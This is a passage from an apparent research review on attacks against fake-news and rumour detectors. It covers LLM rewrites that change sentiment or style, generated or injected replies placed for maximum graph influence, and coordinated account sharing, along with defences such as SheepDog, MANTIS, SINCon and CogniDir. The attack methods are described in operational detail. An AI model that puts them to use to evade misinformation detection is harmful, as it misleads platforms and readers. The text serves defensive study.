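Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed an article's sentiment instead of its publisher style in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They instructed a language model to write positive, negative and neutral versions of each test article without changing, summarising or adding to the facts. The study is usually called AdSent, after its defence.

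An expert in misinformation compared 30 rewrites with their originals, ten for each sentiment. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only seven of the negative ones did. The other three failed mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. With samples this small, ten successes out of ten would not be surprising even if the model changed a fact in one neutral rewrite in five.

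In the main test, the researchers made fake articles positive and real articles negative because earlier work had linked negative sentiment with fake news. They used PolitiFact and GossipCop for this test and kept LUN for a later test of transfer. The table gives macro-F1 before and after the attack.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
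| LLaMA-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

RoBERTa lost the most, 21.5 points on PolitiFact. The zero-shot models lost less, but they started from much lower scores. Some of the losses may not be real errors. If 30 per cent of negative rewrites contain an altered fact, some of the articles labelled "real" in the attacked set had become partly false, and flagging them was partly correct.

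Tahmasebi and colleagues then recorded how each verdict by LLaMA-3.1-8B changed. Adding up their counts for GossipCop, which has 792 real and 792 fake test articles, gives this table:

| Version of the articles | Real articles accepted | Fake articles caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 633 | 267 |
| Positive | 391 | 438 |
| Negative | 361 | 505 |
| Neutral | 630 | 201 |

Emotional language, positive or negative, made LLaMA label more articles as fake, both real and fake ones. A positive rewrite would have hurt a spreader of false news, because LLaMA detected 438 fake articles after positive rewriting and only 267 in their original form. A neutral rewrite would have helped, since it reduced the number of fake articles detected by a quarter and barely changed the total number of real articles labelled fake. On PolitiFact, LLaMA detected 22 of the 45 original fake articles but missed 10 of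 those 22 after neutral rewriting.

The researchers' explanation is that news agencies try to report neutrally, while fake news often uses strong emotion to persuade. A language model trained on large amounts of text has probably learned this association, so it treats a neutral tone as a sign of real news. They found that neutral versions had about the same effect whether they were made from the original article or from a positive or negative rewrite, so the effect seems to depend on the final tone.

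Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a general bias in existing detectors towards classifying neutral text as real news, but some of their results for trained detectors do not fit. When they made every GossipCop article neutral, SheepDog caught 96 per cent of the fakes but accepted only 7 per cent of the real articles, so it labelled most neutral text as fake. A trained DeBERTa detector also leaned towards "fake" on this set, though much less. The evidence for the bias is strongest for zero-shot models.

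Newer zero-shot models may not share the bias towards sober writing either. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested 50 real entertainment articles before and after rewriting them as hard news. The share that GPT-5.2 wrongly called fake rose from 22 to 32 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it stayed at 10 per cent, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 2 to 4 per cent. The sample was small and contained no fake articles, but the sober style did not lower the error rate for any of the three models.

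Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three smaller zero-shot models on the SheepDog rewrites. Sensational and emotional versions cut accuracy to between 58 and 83 per cent of its original value, while neutral and objective ones did little harm. The study measured accuracy over real and fake articles together, which can hide missed fakes, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the AdSent result. Singh and colleagues also note that the emotional rewrites all came from GPT-3.5 and might have disrupted any task, not just fake-news detection.

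More worryingly, they found that LLaMA-3-8B stayed confident in its wrong answers. On LUN, the strongest publisher-style attack cut its accuracy from 87 per cent to 37 per cent, but its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, stayed near 95 per cent. If a platform sent only uncertain cases to human moderators, these errors would not reach them.

### MANTIS and the worst rewrite for each article

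A detector can have a good average score on each type of rewrite and still fail on many articles, because different rewrites fool it on different articles. *MANTIS* (2026) measures this. It rewrites each article along three axes, with two directions on each:

| Axis | More credible direction | Less credible direction |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Mainstream newsroom | Popular tabloid |
| Emotional expression | Neutral | Stronger emotion |
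| Dissemination framing | Public information | Attention and engagement |

Dissemination framing is how a text presents its reason for being shared. A public-information version explains why the details already in an article matter to readers, while an engagement version emphasizes what is surprising or controversial and may invite comments. GPT-5-mini wrote the English versions without access to the labels marking articles as real or fake. Two people then checked 60 pairs, half of them Chinese, and agreed that the factual claims were preserved in 58.

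In the test, each fake article appears in its three more credible versions and each real article in its three less credible ones. The union attack success rate (UASR) is the proportion of correctly classified original articles that the detector gets wrong in at least one of the three. The share of articles that a detector gets right in all four versions, including the original, is therefore

$$A_{\text{all}} = A_{\text{original}} \times (1 - \text{UASR}).$$

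The last column of this table applies the formula to the GossipCop results. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Accuracy on originals | Average accuracy on the three rewrites | Right in all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 55.9 | 52.4 | 36.4 |
| RoBERTa | 74.3 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| SheepDog | 76.3 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| AdSent | 79.4 | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| MANTIS | 78.6 | 78.1 | 74.6 |

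SheepDog misclassified 8.6 per cent of the articles it had originally judged correctly, or about 104 articles, after at least one rewrite. Its average accuracy did not change because each rewrite also corrected some of its earlier mistakes. Average accuracy exceeded worst-case accuracy by about 7 points for SheepDog, 11 for RoBERTa and 16 for zero-shot LLaMA.

Different rewrites also fooled LLaMA on different articles. It misclassified 41 articles only when their style was rewritten, 42 only when their emotion was, and 82 only when their dissemination framing was. An attacker who could try all three rewrites would fool it on far more articles than one who always used the same rewrite.

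Three rewrites are a small sample of what an attacker could write, so the true worst case is probably lower than the figure in the last column. A detector that hardly responds to the text can also have a low UASR, and one that labelled every article real would score zero. Qwen2.5-7B had a UASR of only 10 per cent on GossipCop, but its accuracy on the original articles was 54 per cent, close to guessing.

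The accuracy of a recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on PolitiFact fell from 81 per cent on original articles to between 62 and 66 per cent on the rewrites. The model was used zero-shot and given only the text, so these figures do not cover systems that search for evidence.

### Training on rewritten articles

The simplest defence is adversarial training with rewritten articles. If excited and calm versions of the same story share a label, tone no longer helps the detector predict that label. The detector may still not judge whether the claims are true, because it can use other shortcuts, such as the topic or the people named in the story.

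SheepDog trains on each article along with one rewrite in a sober tone and one in an excited tone. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong verdicts on the original article. The second penalises differences between the verdicts on the original and its rewrites. The third trains the detector to predict the reasons that GPT-3.5 gave for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources. Most of the benefit comes from the rewrites. On the attacked LUN articles, the full version of SheepDog scored 85.6, compared with 84.8 without the reasons and 53.3 without the rewrites, which was hardly better than ordinary RoBERTa.

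One weakness of this method is that a detector may memorise a few fixed tones. To avoid this, *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdStyle, which searches for new tones during training. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes 30 rewriting instructions based on how well earlier ones confused the current detector. AdStyle keeps three that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.

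Park and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random real one (0.5 is chance). Under publisher-style attacks on PolitiFact, the AUC was 0.85 for an ordinary detector, 0.90 for SheepDog and 0.94 for AdStyle. With a tenth of the training data, the scores were 0.61, 0.65 and 0.78, so the search helped most when labelled articles were scarce. On GossipCop with all the data, AdStyle led SheepDog by only about 0.005.

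AdSent removes tone instead of varying it. It uses LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on neutral versions of the training articles, and rewrites every incoming article as neutral before classifying it. On neutral PolitiFact articles, its accuracy was 88 per cent, against 83 for SheepDog. But SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa model, so the training method may not explain the difference. In the MANTIS experiments, a LLaMA-3.1-8B detector fine-tuned only on original articles did better than AdSent on GossipCop (a UASR of 9.1 per cent against 12.9) but worse on PolitiFact (11.8 against 8.6).

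MANTIS, also built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, uses worst-case training. At each step, it runs the current detector on all six rewrites $V(x)$ of an article $x$ and finds the one with the highest loss. It then trains on that rewrite and the original. For one article with label $y$, the loss is

$$\lambda\,\ell(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\max_{v \in V(x)} \ell(v,y), \qquad \ell(v,y) = -\log p(y \mid v).$$

Here $p(y \mid v)$ is the probability the detector gives the recorded label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the original, about 0.7 in the GossipCop experiment. If the detector gives that label a probability of 0.9 on five rewrites and 0.3 on the sixth, it trains on the sixth.

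Choosing the hardest rewrites made a large difference on GossipCop, where the UASR was 9.1 per cent without rewrites, 9.0 with randomly chosen ones and 5.1 with the hardest. On PolitiFact, the figures were 11.8, 9.8 and 7.5. MANTIS also had a lower UASR than AdSent on PolitiFact, but with 90 test articles the difference is about one article.

Training on rewrites repeats any errors in the recorded verdicts and can add new ones. If a rewrite accidentally changes a claim, a label that was right for the original may be wrong for the rewrite. Worst-case training could make this problem worse, because a rewrite with a wrong label will often have a high loss, which makes MANTIS more likely to select it. In the human check, 2 of 60 rewrites had changed a claim, which suggests that such cases are uncommon but does not show how often training selects them.

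### Transfer to new rewrites and datasets

Robustness to some rewrites only partly carries over to new ones. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) tested SheepDog on articles that GPT-4o had rewritten to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. The table gives SheepDog's accuracy.

| Dataset | Original | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
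|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 88.8% | 76.1% | 84.2% | 79.9% | 71.7% |
| GossipCop | 75.9% | 75.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| LUN | 92.6% | 85.9% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

SheepDog's score fell by 17 points on happy versions of PolitiFact articles, even though its training had included emotional rewrites. The same emotions had almost no effect on GossipCop. But SheepDog failed on GossipCop articles rewritten in a neutral tone, so its stability there is limited. The MANTIS test would not reveal this failure because it never rewrites real articles to be neutral.

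MANTIS also lost more accuracy on another paper's rewrites than on its own. On PolitiFact, its accuracy fell from 94 per cent on original articles to 91 per cent on its own style rewrites, and to between 82 and 89 per cent on the four sets of SheepDog publisher-style rewrites. AdSent did better on two of those sets and slightly worse on the other two. AdStyle still outperformed SheepDog when Gemini-Pro wrote the attacks instead of GPT-3.5, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.89.

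Moving to new datasets caused larger losses. SheepDog's accuracy on LUN was 93 per cent after training on LUN, but 67 per cent after training on PolitiFact. It fell to 61 per cent when the LUN articles were also neutral. The MANTIS study trained detectors on English GossipCop articles and tested them on 1,350 Chinese items from Weibo21, a dataset of Weibo posts. MANTIS had a UASR of 19 per cent on these items, compared with 29 per cent for AdSent.

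On the same Chinese posts, the untrained LLaMA-3.1-8B was right on 67 per cent of the originals but only 36 to 49 per cent of the rewrites. MANTIS was right on 61 per cent of the originals and 58 to 61 per cent of the rewrites. Its resistance to rewriting carried over to another language, but it was less accurate on the original posts than the model it started from. Ordinary fine-tuning on celebrity stories might have caused the same loss, and the study has no control to test this.

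These defences did not clearly reduce accuracy on unaltered test articles from the same dataset as the training data. SheepDog was slightly more accurate than RoBERTa on original PolitiFact and GossipCop articles, and MANTIS had a macro-F1 of 78.6 on original GossipCop articles, compared with 77.7 for the same model trained without rewrites. The rewrites may have prevented the usual loss of accuracy because they also served as extra training data. The training data still has to include the original articles. When MANTIS was trained only on the hardest rewrites, its score on unaltered articles fell to 75.2.

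The defences differ more in how much computation they need. MANTIS needs six rewrites of every training article but classifies new articles directly. AdSent has to rewrite each new article before classifying it, and in the Weibo21 test it used 14 hours of GPU time, 84 times as much as MANTIS.

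## False replies added to a conversation

An attacker who does not control a post's text can still reply to it, either to get a false post past the detector or to get an accurate one flagged.

### Why replies affect the verdict

People who reply to a rumour support it, doubt it or deny it, and a detector can learn how these reactions differ from replies to other posts. In *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2021) tracked how the accuracy of their own detector and older ones changed as replies arrived. They used Twitter15, a collection of 1,458 Twitter threads, three quarters of them rumours. When posts had almost no replies, the detectors were about 75 per cent accurate, no better than labelling every post a rumour. Within minutes, their own detector reached 85 per cent and the older ones about 80.

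A detector that gains this much from strangers' replies can also be misled by them. Under the water post, an attacker could surround the link to the normal test results with replies that sound calm or convinced. Conversely, doubtful replies under the water company's accurate notice might get it flagged. Readers expect slang and bad spelling in comments, so clumsy wording attracts less attention there than in an article.

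### Generated comments in MALCOM

*MALCOM*, from 2020, trains a text generator to write fake comments one word at a time, based on the article and the words so far. The generator is trained to write comments that resemble human ones, stay close to the topic of the headline, and move a detector towards the label the attacker wants. Training for the last aim requires white-box access to a detector.

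In the black-box version, the attacker cannot query the target, so they develop the comments on a surrogate. In the experiment, the attacker trains that surrogate on the same data as the target, which is a generous assumption about the attacker's access.

The tests used 4,792 GossipCop articles and 5,476 PHEME posts. White-box attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time on GossipCop and 97 per cent on PHEME. Attacks on five detectors through the surrogate succeeded an average of 92 and 86 per cent of the time, respectively. One generated comment, "why do we need to ruin this season", was fluent and mildly negative but almost unrelated to the article it appeared under, which was about Renée Zellweger's film career.

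These success rates should be discounted somewhat, because they record how often the detector gave the label the attacker wanted, and the paper's unexplained baseline row already averages 54 per cent. If that is the rate with no attack, the surrogate-based comments changed the verdict on about 77 per cent of the remaining articles. Copying a real comment from a related article that had the desired label reached 74 per cent on the same measure, which means much of the weakness comes from how strongly the detectors respond to any comment.

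The main tests also assume an article with no comments yet, so the detector's only input is the article and the malicious text. Existing comments from other people weaken the attack slightly. On GossipCop articles with up to 20 existing comments, white-box success stayed at 80 per cent or more when the attacker added two comments for every five already there.

### One reply and where it goes

MALCOM treats comments as a list, but in a propagation tree the attacker also has to choose which message to answer. Suppose a post claims that water contains cyanide, and a reply links to test results. "This is false" casts doubt on the claim if it is placed under the post, but on the test results if it is placed under the reply. Song and colleagues found that moving an added reply around one thread changed the detector's estimated probability of a rumour from 30 to 70 per cent.

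The position-aware response generator learns both what the reply should say and where to place it. Choosing a single position is all-or-nothing, so it is hard to calculate how a small adjustment would help. During training, the generator attaches the reply to every message at once, with weights that add up to 1, and gradually shifts the weight towards the positions that do the most damage. The attacker has white-box access and adds a single reply.

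The table gives the percentage accuracy of Song and colleagues' detector before and after they trained it on attacked threads. Twitter16 is a smaller collection of the same kind as Twitter15.

| Dataset | Original threads | One reply added | Original threads, after training | One reply added, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 93.5 | 71.1 | 93.1 | 92.4 |
| Twitter16 | 90.2 | 59.8 | 89.7 | 87.9 |
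| PHEME | 84.8 | 74.9 | 83.9 | 82.5 |

On the two Twitter collections, adding one reply pushed the detector's accuracy below what it would have achieved by calling everything a rumour. The reported success rates of 29, 40 and 25 per cent are just 100 minus the accuracy under attack, so they include mistakes the detector was already making. The falls in accuracy imply that the reply overturned at least 24, 34 and 12 per cent of previously correct verdicts.

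Some of the successful replies were crude. The generator replied to a rumour about a police shooting by saying it was "not a false alarm", and to a true report of the broadcaster Terry Wogan's death by expressing disbelief. Real users write such things too, so a detector that has learned to associate stock phrases with a label cannot distinguish sincere replies from planted ones.

### How a few messages come to dominate

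The effect of position depends partly on the arithmetic of the graph network. In the GCN described in the first section, messages $u$ and $v$ exchange information with weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a message's number of connections, counting one to itself. Ignore the learned weights and the non-linear function, and suppose the readout averages all the messages. After one round, the share of message $u$ in that average is proportional to

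$$c_u = \sum_{v \in N(u) \cup \{u\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}},$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours.

Suppose the water post has nine direct replies and nobody has answered any of them. The post has $d = 10$ and each reply has $d = 2$, so $c = 1/10 + 9/\sqrt{20} \approx 2.11$ for the post and $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.72$ for each reply. The post makes up 24 per cent of the average and each reply 8 per cent. A reply that started a long argument would also gain weight, whatever its content.

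The best position for a false reply depends on how the detector collects its information, which a white-box attacker can work out but an outsider has to guess. Answering the busiest message is not always best. A tenth reply would make up 7.6 per cent of the average if it went under the water post, and 9.4 per cent under one of the quiet replies, where it competes with fewer messages. After two rounds, the two positions are almost equal, at about 8 per cent. But some detectors give extra weight to the source post's own vector, and in these a reply directly under the source has more influence. After two rounds, it enters that vector with a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for a reply one step further down.

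### The 2024 attack with a language model

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*, argued that outsiders rarely have white-box access to a detector or a suitable surrogate model. Their attack, HMIA-LLM, needs neither, and they tested it on three datasets against four detectors that use propagation trees.

The attack exploits the way a GNN mixes each message with its neighbours. The language model GPT-3.5 writes a message on the same broad topic as the source post but as different from it in meaning as possible. If the similarity of their vectors, $h_u \cdot h_v / (\lVert h_u \rVert \lVert h_v \rVert)$, is above 0.35, the model tries again. The program then attaches the message where an influence score is highest. *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this score as $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ for a message and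 its neighbour, so it favours busy parts of the tree. The attack adds at most 50 messages and stops as soon as the detector labels the rumour a non-rumour.

The score is a guess about influence based on the shape of the tree, without regard to what a message contains. The calculation above suggests that it will suit some detectors better than others.

Two later teams ran the attack. Zhang and colleagues used it on three tree-based detectors, and accuracy fell by 14 to 43 percentage points when the attacker developed the messages on the detector being attacked. The attack changes only rumours, which make up half of each dataset. If the accuracy figures cover the whole test set, as they appear to, the detectors' verdicts changed for about 27 to 86 per cent of the rumours.

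Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient attack model targeting GNN-based rumor detectors*, reported attack success rates of 64 to 90 per cent on fake news from PolitiFact, GossipCop and Weibo. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the detectors had missed between 2 and 27 per cent of the fake items before any attack. But they used graphs of accounts and news items, where the injected node resembles a new sharer more than a reply, so their figures are weak evidence about the effect of a reply's position in a conversation.

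The average thread in Zhang and colleagues' Twitter data has 1,111 posts, so fifty added messages would be a small change. But a few very large threads raise that average, and the smallest thread has only ten posts. Fifty replies would outnumber those posts five to one, and a moderator would almost certainly notice them. Messages designed to differ from the source might also confuse readers, but none of these tests measured that.

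### Evening out influence with SINCon

Zhang and colleagues' defence, SINCon, starts from the idea that an attacker gains less from targeting important messages if no message is much more important than the others. During training, it makes two copies of each tree. One hides the tenth of messages with the highest influence scores and the other hides the tenth with the lowest. If $P(G)$ is the detector's output for the full tree, the aim is to bring

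$$Q_{\text{high}} = P(G) - P(G_{\text{high hidden}}) \quad \text{and} \quad Q_{\text{low}} = P(G) - P(G_{\text{low hidden}})$$

as close together as possible, and to keep both small.

SINCon does this with contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to some inputs and different vectors to others. The full tree and its two copies should get similar vectors, while trees from other conversations should get different ones. Without the second requirement, the detector could meet the first by giving every tree the same vector.

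The table shows accuracy in per cent when the attacker develops the messages on the same detector.

| Dataset and detector | Original | Attacked | Original, with SINCon | Attacked, with SINCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, BiGCN | 89.8 | 76.0 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
| Twitter, GACL | 87.5 | 53.5 | 85.8 | 82.5 |
| Twitter, GARD | 89.2 | 68.5 | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| Weibo, BiGCN | 91.4 | 64.6 | 90.9 | 87.0 |
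| Weibo, GACL | 92.0 | 49.3 | 90.4 | 85.4 |
| Weibo, GARD | 93.1 | 71.9 | 91.7 | 82.3 |

GACL lost the most accuracy without SINCon, even though its designers used adversarial training to make it resist noise and attacks. Over all 18 combinations, including those where the attacker used a different detector as a surrogate, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on unattacked threads by 1.4 points.

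It is less certain that the gain comes from spreading influence more evenly across messages. When Zhang and colleagues hid random messages instead of the most and least connected ones, BiGCN on Weibo still scored 80 per cent under attack, up from 65 with no defence. So about two thirds of the improvement came from training on incomplete trees of any kind. But random hiding reduced accuracy on unattacked threads more, to 84 per cent, so choosing messages by their connections was still worthwhile.

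### CogniDir and groups of malicious comments

*CogniDir* focuses on the content of malicious comments, which it divides into fact distortion, logical confusion and emotional manipulation. For example, when a health bureau announces that it has recorded no new cases, a comment of the first kind gives an invented case count, one of the second claims that advice to wear masks proves the notice false, and one of the third describes a friend in the hospital who knows about hidden deaths. Three language models wrote the comments. Emotional manipulation was the most effective, with an average success rate of 28 per cent before robust training, compared with 24 per cent for logical confusion and 21 per cent for fact distortion.

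The detector trains on six comments per article and starts with equal numbers from each group. After every round, CogniDir measures the detector's accuracy $a_j$ on group $j$ and the typical probability $q_j$ it gives to the correct label. It combines them into a vulnerability score and sets each group's share of the next round's comments:

$$s_j = -a_j \log q_j - (1-a_j)\log(1-q_j), \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j + 1}{\sum_k (s_k + 1)}.$$

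The rule is meant to give a larger share of comments to groups that the detector handles badly or without confidence, but it may change very little in practice. Early in training, accuracy was 0.82 on fact distortion, 0.69 on logical confusion and 0.59 on emotional manipulation. If $q_j$ equals $a_j$, the shares come to 31, 34 and 35 per cent. With six comments and the paper's rounding, each group supplies two, the same as in an equal split. The paper reports that replacing this rule with another weighting scheme lowered F1 by 11 points on average, and it is hard to see how such small adjustments could account for that.

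The training as a whole clearly helped on the paper's tests. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for CogniDir and GenFEND, an earlier detector that uses comments. Each was tested on the same attacked articles before and after robust training.

| Dataset | Detector | Original comments | Attacked | Attacked, after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | GenFEND | 91.5 | 57.8 | 86.7 |
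| Weibo16 | CogniDir | 95.5 | 79.2 | 94.5 |
| Weibo20 | GenFEND | 89.2 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| Weibo20 | CogniDir | 93.6 | 72.8 | 94.7 |
| RumourEval-19 | GenFEND | 66.2 | 45.6 | 60.6 |
| RumourEval-19 | CogniDir | 82.2 | 55.2 | 81.2 |

The RumourEval-19 test set has only 55 items, 16 of them fake, so a single item can move the score noticeably. The attacks worked in both directions. On Weibo16, malicious comments made GenFEND accept as real 48 per cent of the fake items it had previously caught, and flag as fake 36 per cent of the real items it had previously accepted.

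### The reported 45 per cent reduction

CogniDir's best-known claim is that robust training reduced average attack success by 45 per cent, to 0.116. The paper does not give the starting average. A 45 per cent reduction implies that it was about 0.21, but the mean of the three group averages before training is 0.243, which would make the reduction 52 per cent. The lower figure would fit an average over tests with zero, one, two and three added comments, because success rose from 0.145 with none to 0.287 with three.

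The paper reports a success rate of 0.145 with no added comments, but the rate should be zero, because the paper's definition counts only correct verdicts that become wrong after the attack. The 0.145 probably consists of ordinary mistakes. If so, the 0.116 after training also includes ordinary mistakes, and part of the 45 per cent comes from the detector making fewer errors in general. These averages are not enough to work out how much comes from resistance to malicious comments.

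### Attackers who adapt

None of these defences was tested against an attack redesigned to beat it. Song and colleagues trained the reply generator against their detector, then froze the generator and trained the detector to withstand it. They did not then retrain the generator against the new detector, so the recovery from 71 to 92 per cent on Twitter15 shows resistance only to the frozen generator.

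The attacker in the SINCon tests keeps adding messages until the verdict changes or the budget runs out, so it responds to the detector. But it still places them in busy positions, which is the tactic SINCon trains detectors to resist. An attacker who knew about SINCon might instead scatter messages over quiet parts of the tree.

CogniDir's attacker is weaker still, because its language models write comments without feedback from a detector. The same three models wrote the training and test comments. When one model, Qwen-32B, wrote all of them, the trained detector's F1 on attacked RumourEval-19 items rose to 92 per cent, ten points higher than on the original comments. The paper suggests that the detector may have partly learned to recognise Qwen's style. Mixing three models removed this anomaly, but comments from an unfamiliar model could still do more damage than the table suggests. A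 harder test would be to train a generator like MALCOM's against the trained detector.

### What filtering replies would cost

A platform could avoid this problem by ignoring replies, but on Twitter15 that would lose most of the 10 points of accuracy that Song and colleagues' detector gained in the first few minutes. It would also leave the detector dependent on the source post's wording, which the publisher can rewrite.

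It is hard to filter out fake comments without also removing real ones. MALCOM's tests included a filter that deleted comments with more than one suspected misspelling or too little connection to the article's topic. It sharply reduced the success of attacks that alter words or letters. But the spelling check also removed about a third of the real comments it examined, and MALCOM's comments passed it more often than real ones did, because the generator had learned to produce text with few misspellings. The attacker also selected the most relevant comments using the same measure of relevance as the filter. People may not be much better at detecting fake comments. In a test with 46 responses, paid workers recognised MALCOM's comments as machine-written 61 per cent of the time, but the sample was too small to distinguish that result from guessing.

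Song and colleagues' detector reduces the weight of doubtful replies with an edge filter, which learns how much importance to give each link between messages. Before adversarial training, the filter raised accuracy under attack by about 9 points on Twitter15 and 8 on Twitter16, but by less than half a point on PHEME. It also slightly raised accuracy on unattacked threads. The filter adds a learned amount to each link's normal weight of 1. If that amount lies between 0 and 1, as is usual for such a function, the least trusted link still counts at least half as much as the most trusted.

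The loss of accuracy from SINCon is also small on average, but an important reply can still lose influence in a particular conversation. If the link to the water company's test results attracts a long discussion, SINCon will tend to reduce the link's influence, as it does for every message with many replies. If nobody answers the link, its influence may grow, but so may that of a false reply that nobody answers.

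## Coordinated sharing by controlled accounts

An attacker who controls many accounts can use their sharing histories to make a post look more trustworthy without changing the post or its replies. In a 2023 experiment, Wang and colleagues simulated an agency that runs three kinds of accounts and coordinates what they share.

### Direct and indirect attacks

In a direct attack, a controlled account shares the target post. If the account has mostly shared real news before, the GNN mixes that history into the post's vector. In an indirect attack, a controlled account that has already shared the target shares other posts from trustworthy sources, which makes the account look more credible. Wang and colleagues expect real attackers to prefer the indirect method because the target post and its set of sharers don't change.

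Suppose again that an account's score is the proportion of its shares that were fake. An account that has shared only the water post scores 1.0, and sharing one real story lowers that to 0.5. If the post has three other sharers, all still at 1.0, the average score of its sharers falls from 1.0 to 0.875. Scores are harder to lower for accounts with longer records. An account that has shared eleven fake stories and nothing else would still score 0.79 after sharing three real ones.

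### The simulated accounts and their training

Wang and colleagues did not create any accounts. They chose real ones from the dataset to play each role:

| Role | Meaning | Past shares | New shares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Fully automated account | 1 | 1 |
| Cyborg | Account run partly by a person, partly by software | More than 10 | 3 |
| Crowd worker | Paid person with a credible profile | More than 20, apparently all of real news | 5 |

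On PolitiFact, the 100 bots, 50 cyborgs and 20 crowd workers could add 350 shares in total across 62 target posts, or fewer than six per post. On GossipCop, 1,600 accounts could add 3,000 shares across 1,547 target posts, or about two per post.

A separate learning program, called an agent, controls each type of account. It rates every possible new share by its Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow:

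$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $s$ is the current graph, $a$ is a new share, $R$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the graph after the share. The factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. Each agent favours the share with the highest Q-value, and a central controller combines the three agents' choices in fixed proportions.

All three agents share one reward of +1 or −1, depending on whether the attack fools the detector. This encourages cooperation, because the agent running the bots also benefits when a crowd worker's share changes the verdict. But the reward carries little information. A set of shares that lowers a fake post's score from 0.9 to 0.6 earns the same −1 as a set with no effect, and an agent can earn +1 for useless shares if another agent's shares fooled the detector.

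The reward comes from a surrogate of the same type as the target detector. The paper does not report testing the finished attack on a second detector, so its success rates seem to apply to the surrogates themselves. A separately trained detector would have different weights and might be harder to fool.

It is also unclear how much of the main attack was indirect, as Wang and colleagues describe it. An indirect attack requires accounts that have already shared the target, but crowd workers who have shared only real news cannot have shared a fake target. If shares were spread evenly over the 581 posts, only about 11 of the 100 randomly chosen bots would have shared any of the 62 targets. Also, in the paper's formal definition of an action, the account shares a target post, which would be a direct attack. The results may therefore mix the two methods.

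### Success rates and sampling error

The table shows success rates in per cent, first for random added shares and then for the coordinated attack. The first row repeats the results from the first section for comparison.

| Target posts | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, fake | 14 → 33 | 45 → 92 | 13 → 28 |
| PolitiFact, real | 11 → 22 | 33 → 31 | 15 → 19 |
| GossipCop, fake | 6 → 21 | 28 → 64 | 25 → 36 |
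| GossipCop, real | 8 → 18 | 22 → 89 | 14 → 28 |

The coordinated attack did better than random shares in every case except against the GCN on real PolitiFact posts, where it succeeded 31 per cent of the time and random shares succeeded 33 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the controlled accounts have less influence on real news. This makes sense for crowd workers, whose clean records are unlikely to make a post look worse. But it does not explain the results on GossipCop, where the attack fooled the GCN on 89 per cent of real posts and bots alone fooled it on 80 per cent.

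The paper reports that, against the GAT, GCN and GraphSAGE detectors respectively, the attack improved on random shares by 57.6, 51.1 and 53.6 per cent for fake PolitiFact posts and by 250, 128.6 and 44 per cent for fake GossipCop posts. It divides the PolitiFact gains by the coordinated attack's own success rate (for the GAT, 19 points by 33 per cent), but the GossipCop gains by the success rate of random shares. Dividing by the random rate gives PolitiFact gains of 136, 104 and 115 per cent, so the attack more than doubled the success rate against all three detectors.

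With only 62 targets, these rates are imprecise. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ posts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If all 62 targets were fake, the standard error for the GAT's 33 per cent is 6 points, so the 95 per cent margin is about 12 points either way. The margin is 11 points for GraphSAGE's 28 per cent and 7 for the GCN's 92 per cent. The paper does not give the number of fake targets, and if only half were fake, the margins would be about 1.4 times as wide. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces the effect of luck in training the attack but does not increase the number of posts.

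The 47-point gain against the GCN is too large to be sampling error. The gains against the GAT and GraphSAGE are less certain, and the 5-point difference between those two detectors could easily be due to chance. The exception for real PolitiFact posts amounts to about one post. The GossipCop rates are much more precise because they are based on 1,547 targets.

The paper does not give the error rates before the attack, so some of these successes may be posts that were already misclassified. The GCN was 86.7 per cent accurate on clean data. If half the posts were fake and the GCN made all its mistakes on those, it would have missed about 27 per cent of the fakes. It missed 45 per cent after random shares were added, so the random shares probably caused some of the errors.

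### Whether coordination helped

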